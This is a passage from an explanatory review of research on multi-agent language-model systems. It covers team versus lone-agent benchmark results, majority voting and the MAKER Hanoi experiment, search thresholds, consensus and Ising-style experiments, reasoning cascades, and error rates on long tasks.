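| SWE-Bench Pro, hard tasks (software) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the 11 benchmarks where the company beat an ordinary single agent, letting one agent think longer achieved about four fifths of the total gain. Across 14 benchmarks, the eight separate agents scored within a point of the company on average. The company did best against them on JobBench, where agents have to combine different pieces of work. The separate agents did better on BrowseComp-Internal, where one of the eight often finds the answer and the selector can recognise it.

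The company consistently saved time, reaching similar scores about three times as fast as the lone agent with the same number of tokens and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. Like Anthropic, Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from token counts at fixed processing rates.

More hires did not reliably help. The company's score peaked at four hires on proofs and at two on the hard software tasks. With four hires, it scored 45.2 per cent on proofs, against the lone agent's 38.8, and probably used fewer tokens. This is the best sign here of a gain that extra computing doesn't explain. But the researchers used eight hires as their standard comparison to avoid picking the best size for each benchmark after seeing the results.

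On research and engineering jobs lasting up to 12 hours, companies with two or four hires overtook the lone agent after about 25 minutes but finished only about a point ahead, and the company with eight finished slightly behind the lone agent. Part of the reason may be that larger companies spend more of their time coordinating. On long training tasks, coordination took up 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight.

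### Ten teams of ten

Another way to use a large budget is to divide the agents into small teams that don't communicate with one another. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with 100 agents working alone and with one team of 100. An automatic checker scored every attempt, and only the best result counted. Each agent was a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and worked for 12 hours (six on one of the tasks). The comparison therefore holds agent-hours equal, not tokens.

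The teams had no manager and no assigned roles. Members could post notes, including complete solutions, on a shared forum and read one another's posts. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average across all 12.

| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
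| Classifying nodes in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Formalising a proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up a chip program (KDA) | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up a chip program (Kimi-Linear) | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The best-of-N formula explains why the small teams win. On the network task, a lone agent's score has a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 82. A team's score has a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92. The teams' higher average more than makes up for their having fewer tries. A single team of 100 gets only one try, so it needs a higher average still.

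This explains why it helps to have several teams, but not why a team of ten scores so much higher than a lone agent. On the network task, the average team scored 79.0, while the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1. Both used ten agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the team members shared. One team of ten also beat the best of ten lone agents on 7 of the other 11 tasks. On the KDA task, 8 of the 10 teams beat the best of 100 lone agents.

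The scoring may exaggerate the formalisation result, which looks like the clearest case of a new ability. The task was to fill gaps in a mathematical proof written in Lean, and the score was the percentage filled. A team can combine the gaps filled by different members, whereas best-of-100 keeps only one agent's work. If the lone agents filled different gaps, a simple program that merged their files would have scored above 19.0 without any communication between agents.

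The advantage also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated this task with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lone agents scored about one point higher than teams at every budget. Of the eight tasks they repeated, the two methods tied on three and teams still won clearly on two. The stronger model therefore didn't always remove the teams' advantage, but a gain measured with one model may not appear with another.

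If spending is held equal instead, the buyer can choose a better model rather than more agents. A team of ten Qwen agents costs roughly as much to run as one or two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the formalisation task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for five Sol agents at the same price. Across eight tasks, each side won four.

Results for teams of 100 are less certain. On all four tasks where the researchers tried them, scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. But they ran each of these sizes only once or twice per task. The forum's index also listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent hadn't read, so members of the largest teams may have lost track of useful results. On the network task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, beating the teams of ten, so ten isn't the best team size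 for every task.

Giving one agent more time did not make up the difference. On the network task, the average lone agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. A pair working together for six hours, at the same total cost as one agent working for 12, scored 57.4, but the better of two agents working separately scored 57.6. The pair's gain therefore came from having a second attempt, and only larger teams clearly benefited from sharing.

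### The game that only teams finished

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, report a large difference between teams and lone agents. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Each game has 6 to 10 levels, and an agent has to work out the rules by playing. On the game LP85, none of 64 lone agents cleared every level, while teams of five did so in 13 of 20 trials.

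A lone agent failed to finish the game in all 64 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent limit, so the results don't show that one agent never finishes. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would finish only 21 per cent of the time, so the team's advantage is real.

The researchers also gave one agent the whole team's allowance of moves, five times the usual amount for a single agent. On LP85, it cleared each level in at most 10 per cent of its trials. They then made teams of five share one agent's usual allowance. No team got past the first level, and the single agent did better. Cooperation helped only when each member had enough moves to explore the game properly.

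Over all 25 games, teams of five finished 8.0 per cent, while the best of five separate agents finished 2.2 per cent. It took 33 separate agents to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three. Teams used more tokens than the same number of separate agents, nearly twice as many by the end. But the 33 separate agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five they matched, so teams also did better at equal tokens when the budget was above about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Below that, separate agents did better.

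A simple calculation shows how sharing could produce such a large difference. Suppose a game has eight levels, and each agent has an even chance of working out each one. A lone agent has to work out all eight, so its chance of finishing is 0.5⁸, or 0.4 per cent. A team of N agents that shares every discovery fails at a level only if all N fail, so its chance of finishing is (1 − 0.5^N)⁸.

| Agents | Best of N separate agents | Team that shares each level |
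|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 34% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 78% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 99% |

With these chances, 64 agents working alone would probably all fail, while a team of five would usually finish. Matching such a team would take about 380 separate agents. Real agents don't share perfectly, and their chances differ between levels, but the same pattern appears on LP85.

The calculation also helps us decide whether something new has appeared. The team follows a different formula from the separate agents, so a planner who had tested only lone agents would badly underestimate it. But the same formula applies to teams of two or more, and its result rises smoothly with team size, so tests on teams of two and three would give a good forecast for five. The formula changes because someone outside the team decides to let the agents share, not because there are more agents.

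This kind of sharing needs a reliable sign of progress, such as reaching the next level in a game. Park and colleagues found no such benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better. Pairs of agents did better than one agent, but no better than two separate attempts.

Two other tasks did have a clear score. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The researchers ran 60 lone agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both sides had the same agent-hours. The best team's program filled 94.5 per cent of the space, compared with 88.3 per cent for the best lone agent's. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most neighbours, but its own version was too slow to help. A second agent wrote a fast version from the message alone, and a third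 extended the idea to the walls of the box.

In the other task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 bytes for the smallest known program written by a human. These team results are the best from small numbers of runs, so they are better evidence of what a team can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

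LP85 also shows that a team's special ability can be temporary. Five copies of Sonnet 4.6 could finish a game that one copy almost certainly couldn't finish reliably, but lone agents gained much the same ability with the next generation of models. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on the benchmark by themselves.

### Better organisation, same model

The agents in Park's and Wang's teams were ordinary models that the researchers had not trained to cooperate. They relied on simple instructions, such as to try different approaches and copy a teammate only after seeing a better result. Two other projects show how much a team's design can change its results when the model stays the same.

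*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) reports new tests on PlanCraft, the Minecraft planning test on which every team in the study by Kim and colleagues had done worse than a single agent. One agent solved 60.7 per cent of 117 problems. Three arrangements in which agents discussed the problem or reported to a coordinator solved between 39 and 52 per cent. The AutoSwarm system solved 74.4 per cent. It states in advance what each agent must deliver, and it doesn't let other agents build on a result until a supervisor has accepted it. Without that review, the score dropped to 61.5 per cent.

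This shows that a team's poor result on PlanCraft need not come from the task alone. But agents that worked in parallel without exchanging messages solved 70.1 per cent of the problems, only five problems fewer than AutoSwarm. Li and colleagues ran each arrangement once, so chance could explain a gap of that size. The success rates also don't show which arrangement was best for its cost.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes a larger example from its own work. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the company's old and new systems for running large groups of agents, or swarms. Both systems had to write the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code. In each, some agents plan and others carry out the plans.

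With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between agents editing the same files, before Cursor paused it. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80 per cent of the tests. Cursor had given the new swarm a neutral agent to settle conflicts, a way to split overly large files, and rules to stop two planners from making the same decision. The new swarm also beat the old one when both used other models.

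The old swarm made changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, which would have looked impressive to anyone counting them. But this compares two swarms. Cursor also ran single agents, but it graded them only informally and draws no conclusion about their quality. Lin's account, which comes from the company that built the system, is therefore good evidence that organisation matters but no evidence that a swarm can do what one agent can't. The new swarm cost between $1,339 and $10,565 depending on the models used, so even two successful swarms can differ greatly in cost.

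### Training agents to cooperate

The most direct evidence that training matters comes from Avalon-M1. Moving from one agent to a company with eight hires raised its average score on 16 benchmarks by 3.6 points. The same change lowered the average for two models without Avalon-M1's training, by 2.7 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 5.2 for Inkling Small. Nemotron and Avalon-M1 started from the same base model, so their difference comes from later training.

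That training may have taught Avalon-M1 to use one particular set of tools more than to cooperate in general. Unlike the other models, it had practised hiring specialists and using the message board. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A later study points out that they also didn't compare the company with the best of several agents from a model trained to work alone on the same budget.

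That study, by Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, made the missing comparison on two small tasks. They trained groups of four copies of a very small model, with either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The agents had no assigned roles and decided for themselves when to send or read messages. Each group shared one reward, which was slightly lower if the group used more tokens.

In the first task, each agent received a secret number, and at least one had to submit the complete list in order. A single agent can't do this at any budget because it doesn't have the other numbers. Groups of four trained on the shared reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own answer, groups succeeded 13 per cent of the time, because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and withhold their own.

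Without further training, the shared-reward groups kept their advantage over the other trained groups at up to 12 agents, three times their training size. At 16, every method performed poorly. This decline could happen without any threshold, because each agent needs more messages to succeed as the group grows. Suppose each message has a 96.5 per cent chance of arriving and being recorded correctly. An agent in a group of four then has a 90 per cent chance of collecting the other three numbers, but an agent in a group of 16 has a 59 per cent chance of collecting the other 15.

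The second task allows a more direct comparison with equal resources, since one agent could solve it. Each agent searched its own copy of a maze of branching corridors for an exit. Jha and colleagues compared the trained groups with separate agents given the same amount of training and the same token allowance. Six cooperating agents succeeded about seven percentage points more often than the best of six separate agents, and nearly as often as the best of eight. The advantage shrank in larger groups because the best separate agent almost always found the exit too.

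This is the fairest evidence that training agents together adds something beyond training them well, but the effect is modest. It comes from two artificial tasks, with one training run for each method. Agents rewarded individually explored the maze about as well as agents that shared a reward. A shared reward was essential only where an agent gained nothing by helping the others.

Training for cooperation therefore looks more like a new source of improvement than a change of regime. Useful cooperation already appears without it, in the teams that finished LP85 and in Wang's teams of ten. Avalon-M1's companies also changed gradually. Over training, the share that reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and the share of "lead engineers" among the agents they hired for software jobs rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. The closest parallel is the bend of 2024, when developers learned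 to train models to reason and progress sped up. A planner who extrapolates from today's teams could again forecast too little progress, but the cause would be a change in how developers train agents, not a team passing some critical size.

Nobody has yet tested this properly with a strong model. A proper test would train one copy to work alone and another to work in groups, using the same amount of compute for each, and then give both a long task with a clear measure of progress. It would compare teams of 2, 5, 20 and 100 with agents working separately on the same total number of tokens. If the group-trained model's advantage followed one curve across those sizes, training would have made each added agent more useful. If a curve fitted to the small teams failed to predict the results of the large ones, that would be evidence that performance scales differently beyond some team size.

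## Whether groups of agents undergo phase transitions

The change in a phase transition gets sharper as the system grows, whereas a crossover stays gradual at every size. Mathematicians can prove that this sharpening happens in one simple case, a group that decides by majority vote. It is harder to tell whether it happens in groups of language models, partly because most experiments on large groups measure whether the agents agree rather than whether they can do anything new.

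### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The table gives this chance for three sizes of group.

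| Each voter is right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% | about 0% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | about 100% |

The majority goes from usually wrong to usually right as the voters' accuracy, p, passes one half. The range of p over which this happens narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, and in an infinite group the curve becomes a vertical step. Majority voting therefore passes the most demanding test for a phase transition, with p as the control parameter and n as the system size.

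But a group can cross this threshold only if its voters become more accurate, and adding voters doesn't change how accurate each one is.

Copies of one model also make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose that on one question in five all the copies give the same answer, and on the rest their errors are independent. If each copy is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right at most 92 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. In an infinite group, the majority's accuracy then jumps from 10 to 90 per cent, instead of from 0 to 100, as each copy's accuracy passes one half.

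### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can also turn a small advantage at each step into the ability to finish a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes on the 20-disk version.

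Their system, called MAKER, asks for one move at a time. An agent, here just a single call to a model, receives the current arrangement of disks, the previous move and a general strategy. It replies with the next move and the arrangement that results. Several agents answer the same question until one answer leads every other by k votes, and the winning arrangement goes to the next group of agents. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

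1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The next table shows what is needed, under this formula, for a 95 per cent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Each answer is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

The number of votes needed grows without limit as p falls towards one half, which is again Condorcet's threshold. Below one half, requiring a larger lead makes failure more likely. If the wrong votes are split among several moves, the right move can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other.

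Using OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini and a required lead of three votes, MAKER made every move correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model had become confused. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. They were both wrong much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

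Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem a single agent could not. MAKER did gain a capability, but it did so by dividing the task into moves and checking each one. The agents did not discuss anything, and one copy of the model would have done equally well by answering each question several times, starting afresh each time. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Most real jobs don't divide so neatly, and large steps make voting very expensive because two agents rarely produce the same long answer. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, voting on blocks of a thousand moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

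### Searching together

In MAKER, agents vote on the same small question. Agents in a team can instead divide up a search and tell one another which possibilities they have ruled out. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a team has a threshold in the number of other agents each agent hears from.

An absorbing state is one that a system can't leave once it has entered it. An epidemic reaches one when nobody is infected, because nobody is left to pass on the disease. In the search model, wrong candidates play the part of the infected people. A candidate is a partial answer made up of several statements, such as "setting 1 is on and setting 4 is off". In each round, every agent does the following:

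1. It tests some of its candidates and discards those that fail.
2. It receives test results from d other agents and discards every candidate they rule out.
3. It extends each surviving candidate in b different ways by adding one more statement.

The search enters the solved state when the total number of wrong candidates across all agents falls towards zero. Only the right candidate then remains, so the team is certain to find it in the time allowed.

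The critical number of contacts follows from the balance between the last two steps. Suppose each agent runs m tests per round, and a single test result has a chance q of ruling out a particular wrong candidate. That candidate survives the results from all d contacts with probability (1 − mq)^d, and each survivor produces b new candidates. The number of wrong candidates therefore changes each round by a factor of about

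r = b(1 − mq)^d

Wrong candidates multiply faster than the team can remove them if r is above 1 on average, and die out if it is below 1. The critical number of contacts is the value of d at which growth and decline cancel out over the whole search.

Take a search with 16 possible statements, in which every candidate branches in two and each agent runs one test per round. A candidate with one statement has a 1 in 16 chance of containing the statement that a test has refuted. With two statements the chance is 2 in 16, and with three it is 3 in 16. Over three rounds, the number of wrong candidates changes by a factor of

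2³ × (15/16 × 14/16 × 13/16)^d, or about 8 × 0.67^d

Each extra contact cuts the final number of wrong candidates by a third. With five contacts, the number still grows by 5 per cent, and with six it falls by 30 per cent. The threshold in this simplified calculation is just above five, while the published prediction for a task of this size is 6.1.

Many searches have no such threshold. A wrong guess at a password gives no information about the other guesses, so agents gain little by reporting it. When each clue leads to the next, the team has to wait for every step, however much its members communicate. The effect is strongest when the same statement appears in many candidates, because one failed test then rules out all of them.

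The control parameter is the number of contacts an agent has, which can't exceed the number of other agents. Reaching a threshold just above five therefore takes a team of at least seven, which makes this one of the few theories to predict a minimum team size for a capability. However, nothing changes abruptly at that size, because the sixth contact reduces the number of wrong candidates by the same proportion as the fifth.

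Simple programs following fixed rules closely matched the theory, although on one task they needed on average 17 per cent more contacts than predicted. Zheng and colleagues then tested groups of 40 agents based on four language models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Luna. In one condition, software automatically sent every result to an agent's contacts. In another, the agents decided what to report. The table shows the range of critical values across the four models.

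| Task | Predicted contacts | Automatic reports | Agents choose what to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden set of values | 6.1 | 6.4–6.9 | 7.1–16.0 |
| Finding the settings behind a fault in aircraft software | 10.9 | 10.1–12.9 | 12.9–29.2 |
| Finding the terms of an equation of motion | 6.1 | 8.2–11.0 | 8.5–17.1 |

With automatic reports, the first two tasks came close to the theory's predictions. Much of the remaining gap came from agents that did not share their results. Negative results rule candidates out, but Qwen3.5-9B agents working for the team passed on only 36 per cent of theirs, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-6 Luna.

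The theory also assumes that agents choose tests at random, but capable models all tend to choose the most informative test. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna more time to reason, the number of different statements its agents tested on the aircraft task fell from 25.5 to 11.3. The agents therefore needed more contacts to meet the theory's criterion for the "solved state", even though each was at least as likely to complete the search. The critical values are also approximate. The researchers tested only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 contacts, so a value near 6 is interpolated between 0 and 8.

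In a separate test with 80 agents, success rose with the number of contacts over a relatively narrower range as the hidden answer grew from three statements to eight. A phase transition should sharpen like this as a system gets larger, but "larger" here means a longer answer. The researchers did not test whether the rise also sharpens with the number of agents, and it was still smooth at the answer lengths they tried.

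### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In the experiments with the largest groups, the agents had no problem to solve. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on one such experiment, which had just appeared in *Science Advances* as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families.

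Half of a group's agents start with one arbitrary option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The software picks one agent at a time, shows it the other agents' current choices and asks it to choose an option. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing. In groups of 50, agents based on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimous agreement in all 20 runs, while those based on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

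De Marzo's team measured how strongly each model followed the majority. If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the chance that an agent picks the first was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number β is the "majority force". In a group split 60 to 40, an agent joins the larger side 60 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 77 per cent of the time if β is 3.

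Physicists use the same formula for the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every spin interacts with every other. That model has a continuous phase transition at β = 1. The two options stay about equally popular until β rises above 1, when one of them gains a lasting majority.

The study's critical group size comes from a stricter requirement, which is that every agent must agree. Even when the rest of the group is unanimous, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and it can easily become unanimous only if that number is about one or less, which means

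β > ½ ln N

The minimum β required is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If β is too low, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size. The critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the minimum at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

This threshold comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring. With β at 3, a group of 1,000 would typically have two or three dissenters. Under the study's scoring, that group would fail to coordinate, even though more than 99 per cent of its members agree.

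Another part does not depend on the scoring. For most of the models, β fell as groups grew, and for some it dropped below 1, where even a stable majority disappears. The models had no comparable trouble with simple counting tasks on longer lists, so difficulty counting supporters doesn't seem to explain the decline. This is the best evidence that adding agents alone can move a group of language models from one regime to another.

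It does not test whether the change sharpens as groups grow, though, because the majority force, β, also changed when the researchers added agents. They would have needed to hold β at several fixed values, for example by altering the prompt, and compare groups of different sizes at each. The evidence is also thin for the largest groups, since the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree comes from three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

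### Luck in small groups

In the experiment by De Marzo's team, agreement became harder as groups grew. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that larger groups became more predictable in a game where agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group.

In each round of this "naming game", two agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers used Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with 11 pairs of words that earlier work had linked to social bias, such as "her" and "his".

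Running thousands of real agents would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated groups using recorded probabilities. An agent in this game can have only 1,365 different memories, and for each one they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word. The simulations agreed closely with games played by the models themselves.

The rate at which groups of 24 agents settled on each word often differed from a single agent's preference. Some groups exaggerated the agent's preference, others developed one where the agent had none, and a few reversed it. For example, a lone Llama agent slightly preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

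Larger groups settled on the same word in more of their runs. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups chose "African" in 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs at four increasing group sizes. The size at which every run ended with the same word ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

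The reason is that a few chance matches early on can give either word a lead in a small group, and the rest then follow. In a large group, chance matches average out, leaving the models' slight tendency to favour one word when their memories are mixed. Chance differences shrink roughly as 1/√N, so if that tendency is a tenth as strong, the group would need to be about a hundred times larger to follow it reliably.

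Flint and colleagues describe a critical population size beyond which the outcome is certain, but their results fit a gradual change better. The agents follow the same rules at every group size, and the word that loses in large groups becomes steadily less likely to win as groups grow. If its chance of winning falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a researcher who runs 1,000 simulations at each size will see it win about ten times at the smaller size and probably never at the larger one. The apparent threshold therefore depends partly on the number of runs. The researchers also did not vary a separate control parameter, such as the strength of the models' initial preference, to see whether the change from one winning word to the other becomes sharper in larger groups.

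### Influence or shared bias

Agents can agree because they influence one another or because they started with the same preference. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate these causes by arranging agents on a square grid like the spins in the Ising model.

Each agent held the state "yes" or "no". On its turn, it saw the states of its four nearest neighbours and chose its own. The control parameter was the model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random as it rises. De Nobili used three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 mini and Mistral 7B) on grids of 100 to 576 agents, and up to 1,225 for Mistral.

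All three models became less orderly as the temperature rose, though Mistral stayed close to full agreement in many runs. For each model, the group's susceptibility, which measures how much its average opinion fluctuates, peaked at some temperature. The peaks were taller on larger grids, as they would be near a phase transition. In the Ising model, the peak height grows as L^1.75, where L is the grid's side length. De Nobili measured exponents of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi and 2.01 for Mistral.

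Phi's match with the Ising value looks like strong evidence of a transition, but De Nobili shows that it is a coincidence. He fitted a formula to the records of individual choices:

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = 2(h + Jk)

Here k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", J measures the neighbours' influence, and h measures the agent's own bias. For Phi, J was about zero at every temperature, so its agents hardly reacted to one another. Neighbours had the most influence on Llama agents, with J about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but h was about 2.8. With those values, an agent gives its preferred answer 94 per cent of the time even when all four neighbours give the other one.

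In the Ising model, any outside field that favours one direction replaces the phase transition with a smooth crossover. The agents' built-in bias acts as such a field. De Nobili therefore concludes that all three models showed crossovers, in which randomness gradually overcame a shared preference.

Something else must explain the growing peaks, and for Mistral one possibility is how he combined his runs. To offset the bias, he swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half of them. Near Mistral's peak on a 20 × 20 grid, the average strength of agreement was about 1.0 in one half of the runs and 0.5 in the other. Pooling two sets with different averages creates variation that doesn't shrink as the grid grows. If the averages were still 1.0 and 0.5 on the largest grid, this alone would produce a peak of about 64, and he measured about 80. A peak that grows with size is therefore weak evidence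 of a phase transition unless the researcher also shows that the agents affect one another.

The choice of words may explain why this study found far less influence than De Marzo's team did. That team found that models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", so it used arbitrary letters instead and swapped them at random. It also tested larger models. De Nobili acknowledges that his results depend heavily on the prompt, and a less biased prompt might still reveal a real transition.

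### Cascades of reasoning

Physicists also look at the sizes of events for signs of a transition. Near a critical point, a small disturbance may die out at once or spread through the whole system, and the sizes of these events often follow a power law. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) found a similar pattern in teams of agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks.

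They recorded about 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents, using several models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 7B. When one agent makes a claim, others may revise it, contradict it, delegate parts of the work it creates or merge it with other claims. Everything that follows from one original claim is a cascade. The chance of a cascade of size x was roughly proportional to

x^(−α) e^(−x/c)

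where c is the size above which cascades become much rarer. For total activity, α was 2.22. Below the cut-off, this means that cascades at least ten times as large are about 17 times as rare. If sizes followed a bell curve instead, such large cascades would almost never occur. Venkatesh and Cui say that α always lay between 2 and 3, but their own results for particular tasks and team structures range from 1.82 to 3.07.

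Their theory includes a real threshold. Let λ be the average number of new claims that each claim produces. If λ is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − λ) claims, which is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. If λ is above 1, a cascade can grow until something stops it. They suggest that teams operate near λ = 1. But a power law doesn't establish this, because it can also arise when agents prefer to work on claims that have already attracted attention. Venkatesh and Cui observed this preference as well.

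The largest cascades grew roughly as N^0.85, or about 34-fold between 8 agents and 512. That is close to the growth expected from drawing more cascades from the same distribution, because a larger sample is likely to have a larger maximum. Larger teams also had larger tasks, which could lengthen cascades by itself. The fitted exponents varied in small teams but settled at around 64 agents and stayed about the same up to 512, which is, if anything, evidence against a change of regime in this range.

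The results on merging are more worrying for large teams. The largest number of claims that agents combined in one step grew only as N^0.42, or about sixfold. The rate at which agents merged claims fell as both teams and cascades grew, from 0.21 for short cascades in small teams to 0.07 for the largest 1 per cent of cascades in teams of 512. Teams succeeded most often at moderate levels of activity, and 68 per cent of the runs with the most intense activity failed. Hard tasks may cause both intense activity and failure, but prompting agents to merge claims when merging had fallen behind raised success rates, so poor merging probably contributed to the failures. Performance here gets worse because merging grows more slowly than cascades do, which requires no threshold.

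### Agreement and ability

In the experiments on letters, word pairs and grids, the questions had no right answer, so the results can show that a group becomes more or less united, but not that it becomes more capable. De Marzo told Öz that his results show a basic ingredient is present, "not that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

Agreement can reduce a group's ability. Suppose 101 agents face a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If they all answer separately, about 40 typically disagree with the rest, but the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose the first three answer separately and the other 98 copy the majority of those three. At least 100 of the 101 agents then agree, but the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time. The second group would look much better coordinated, but it uses the knowledge of only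 three agents.

De Nobili argues that agreement among agents is informative when it comes from influence rather than shared bias. This example suggests otherwise, since copying, like shared bias, removes the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. In the Flag Game, too, groups of four agents often agreed on the wrong country, while groups of 128 usually split.

Influence helps more when agents pass on evidence instead of opinions. When an agent in the search model reports a failed test, its contacts can safely discard every candidate the test rules out. The teams that finished the game LP85 had a similar advantage, because reaching the next level confirmed that a discovery was correct. By contrast, an agent that sees only that 60 other agents prefer the letter k learns nothing about whether k is right.

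## Whether gradual progress can have abrupt effects

Even if models and groups of agents change gradually as they grow, what people can do with them might change abruptly. A modest drop in an agent's error rate can make a previously hopeless job practical. And if AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement can bring the next one sooner. In both cases, a planner could forecast the underlying ability correctly and still badly misjudge its consequences.

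### Long jobs

Suppose an agent has an independent chance ε of making a fatal mistake at each step of a job. Its chance of finishing n steps is (1 − ε)^n, the same arithmetic that makes exact-match scores jump. This chance falls to one half after about 0.69/ε steps.

| Errors per step | Steps with even odds of success | Chance of finishing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 69 | 5% |
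| 0.5% | 138 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 97% |

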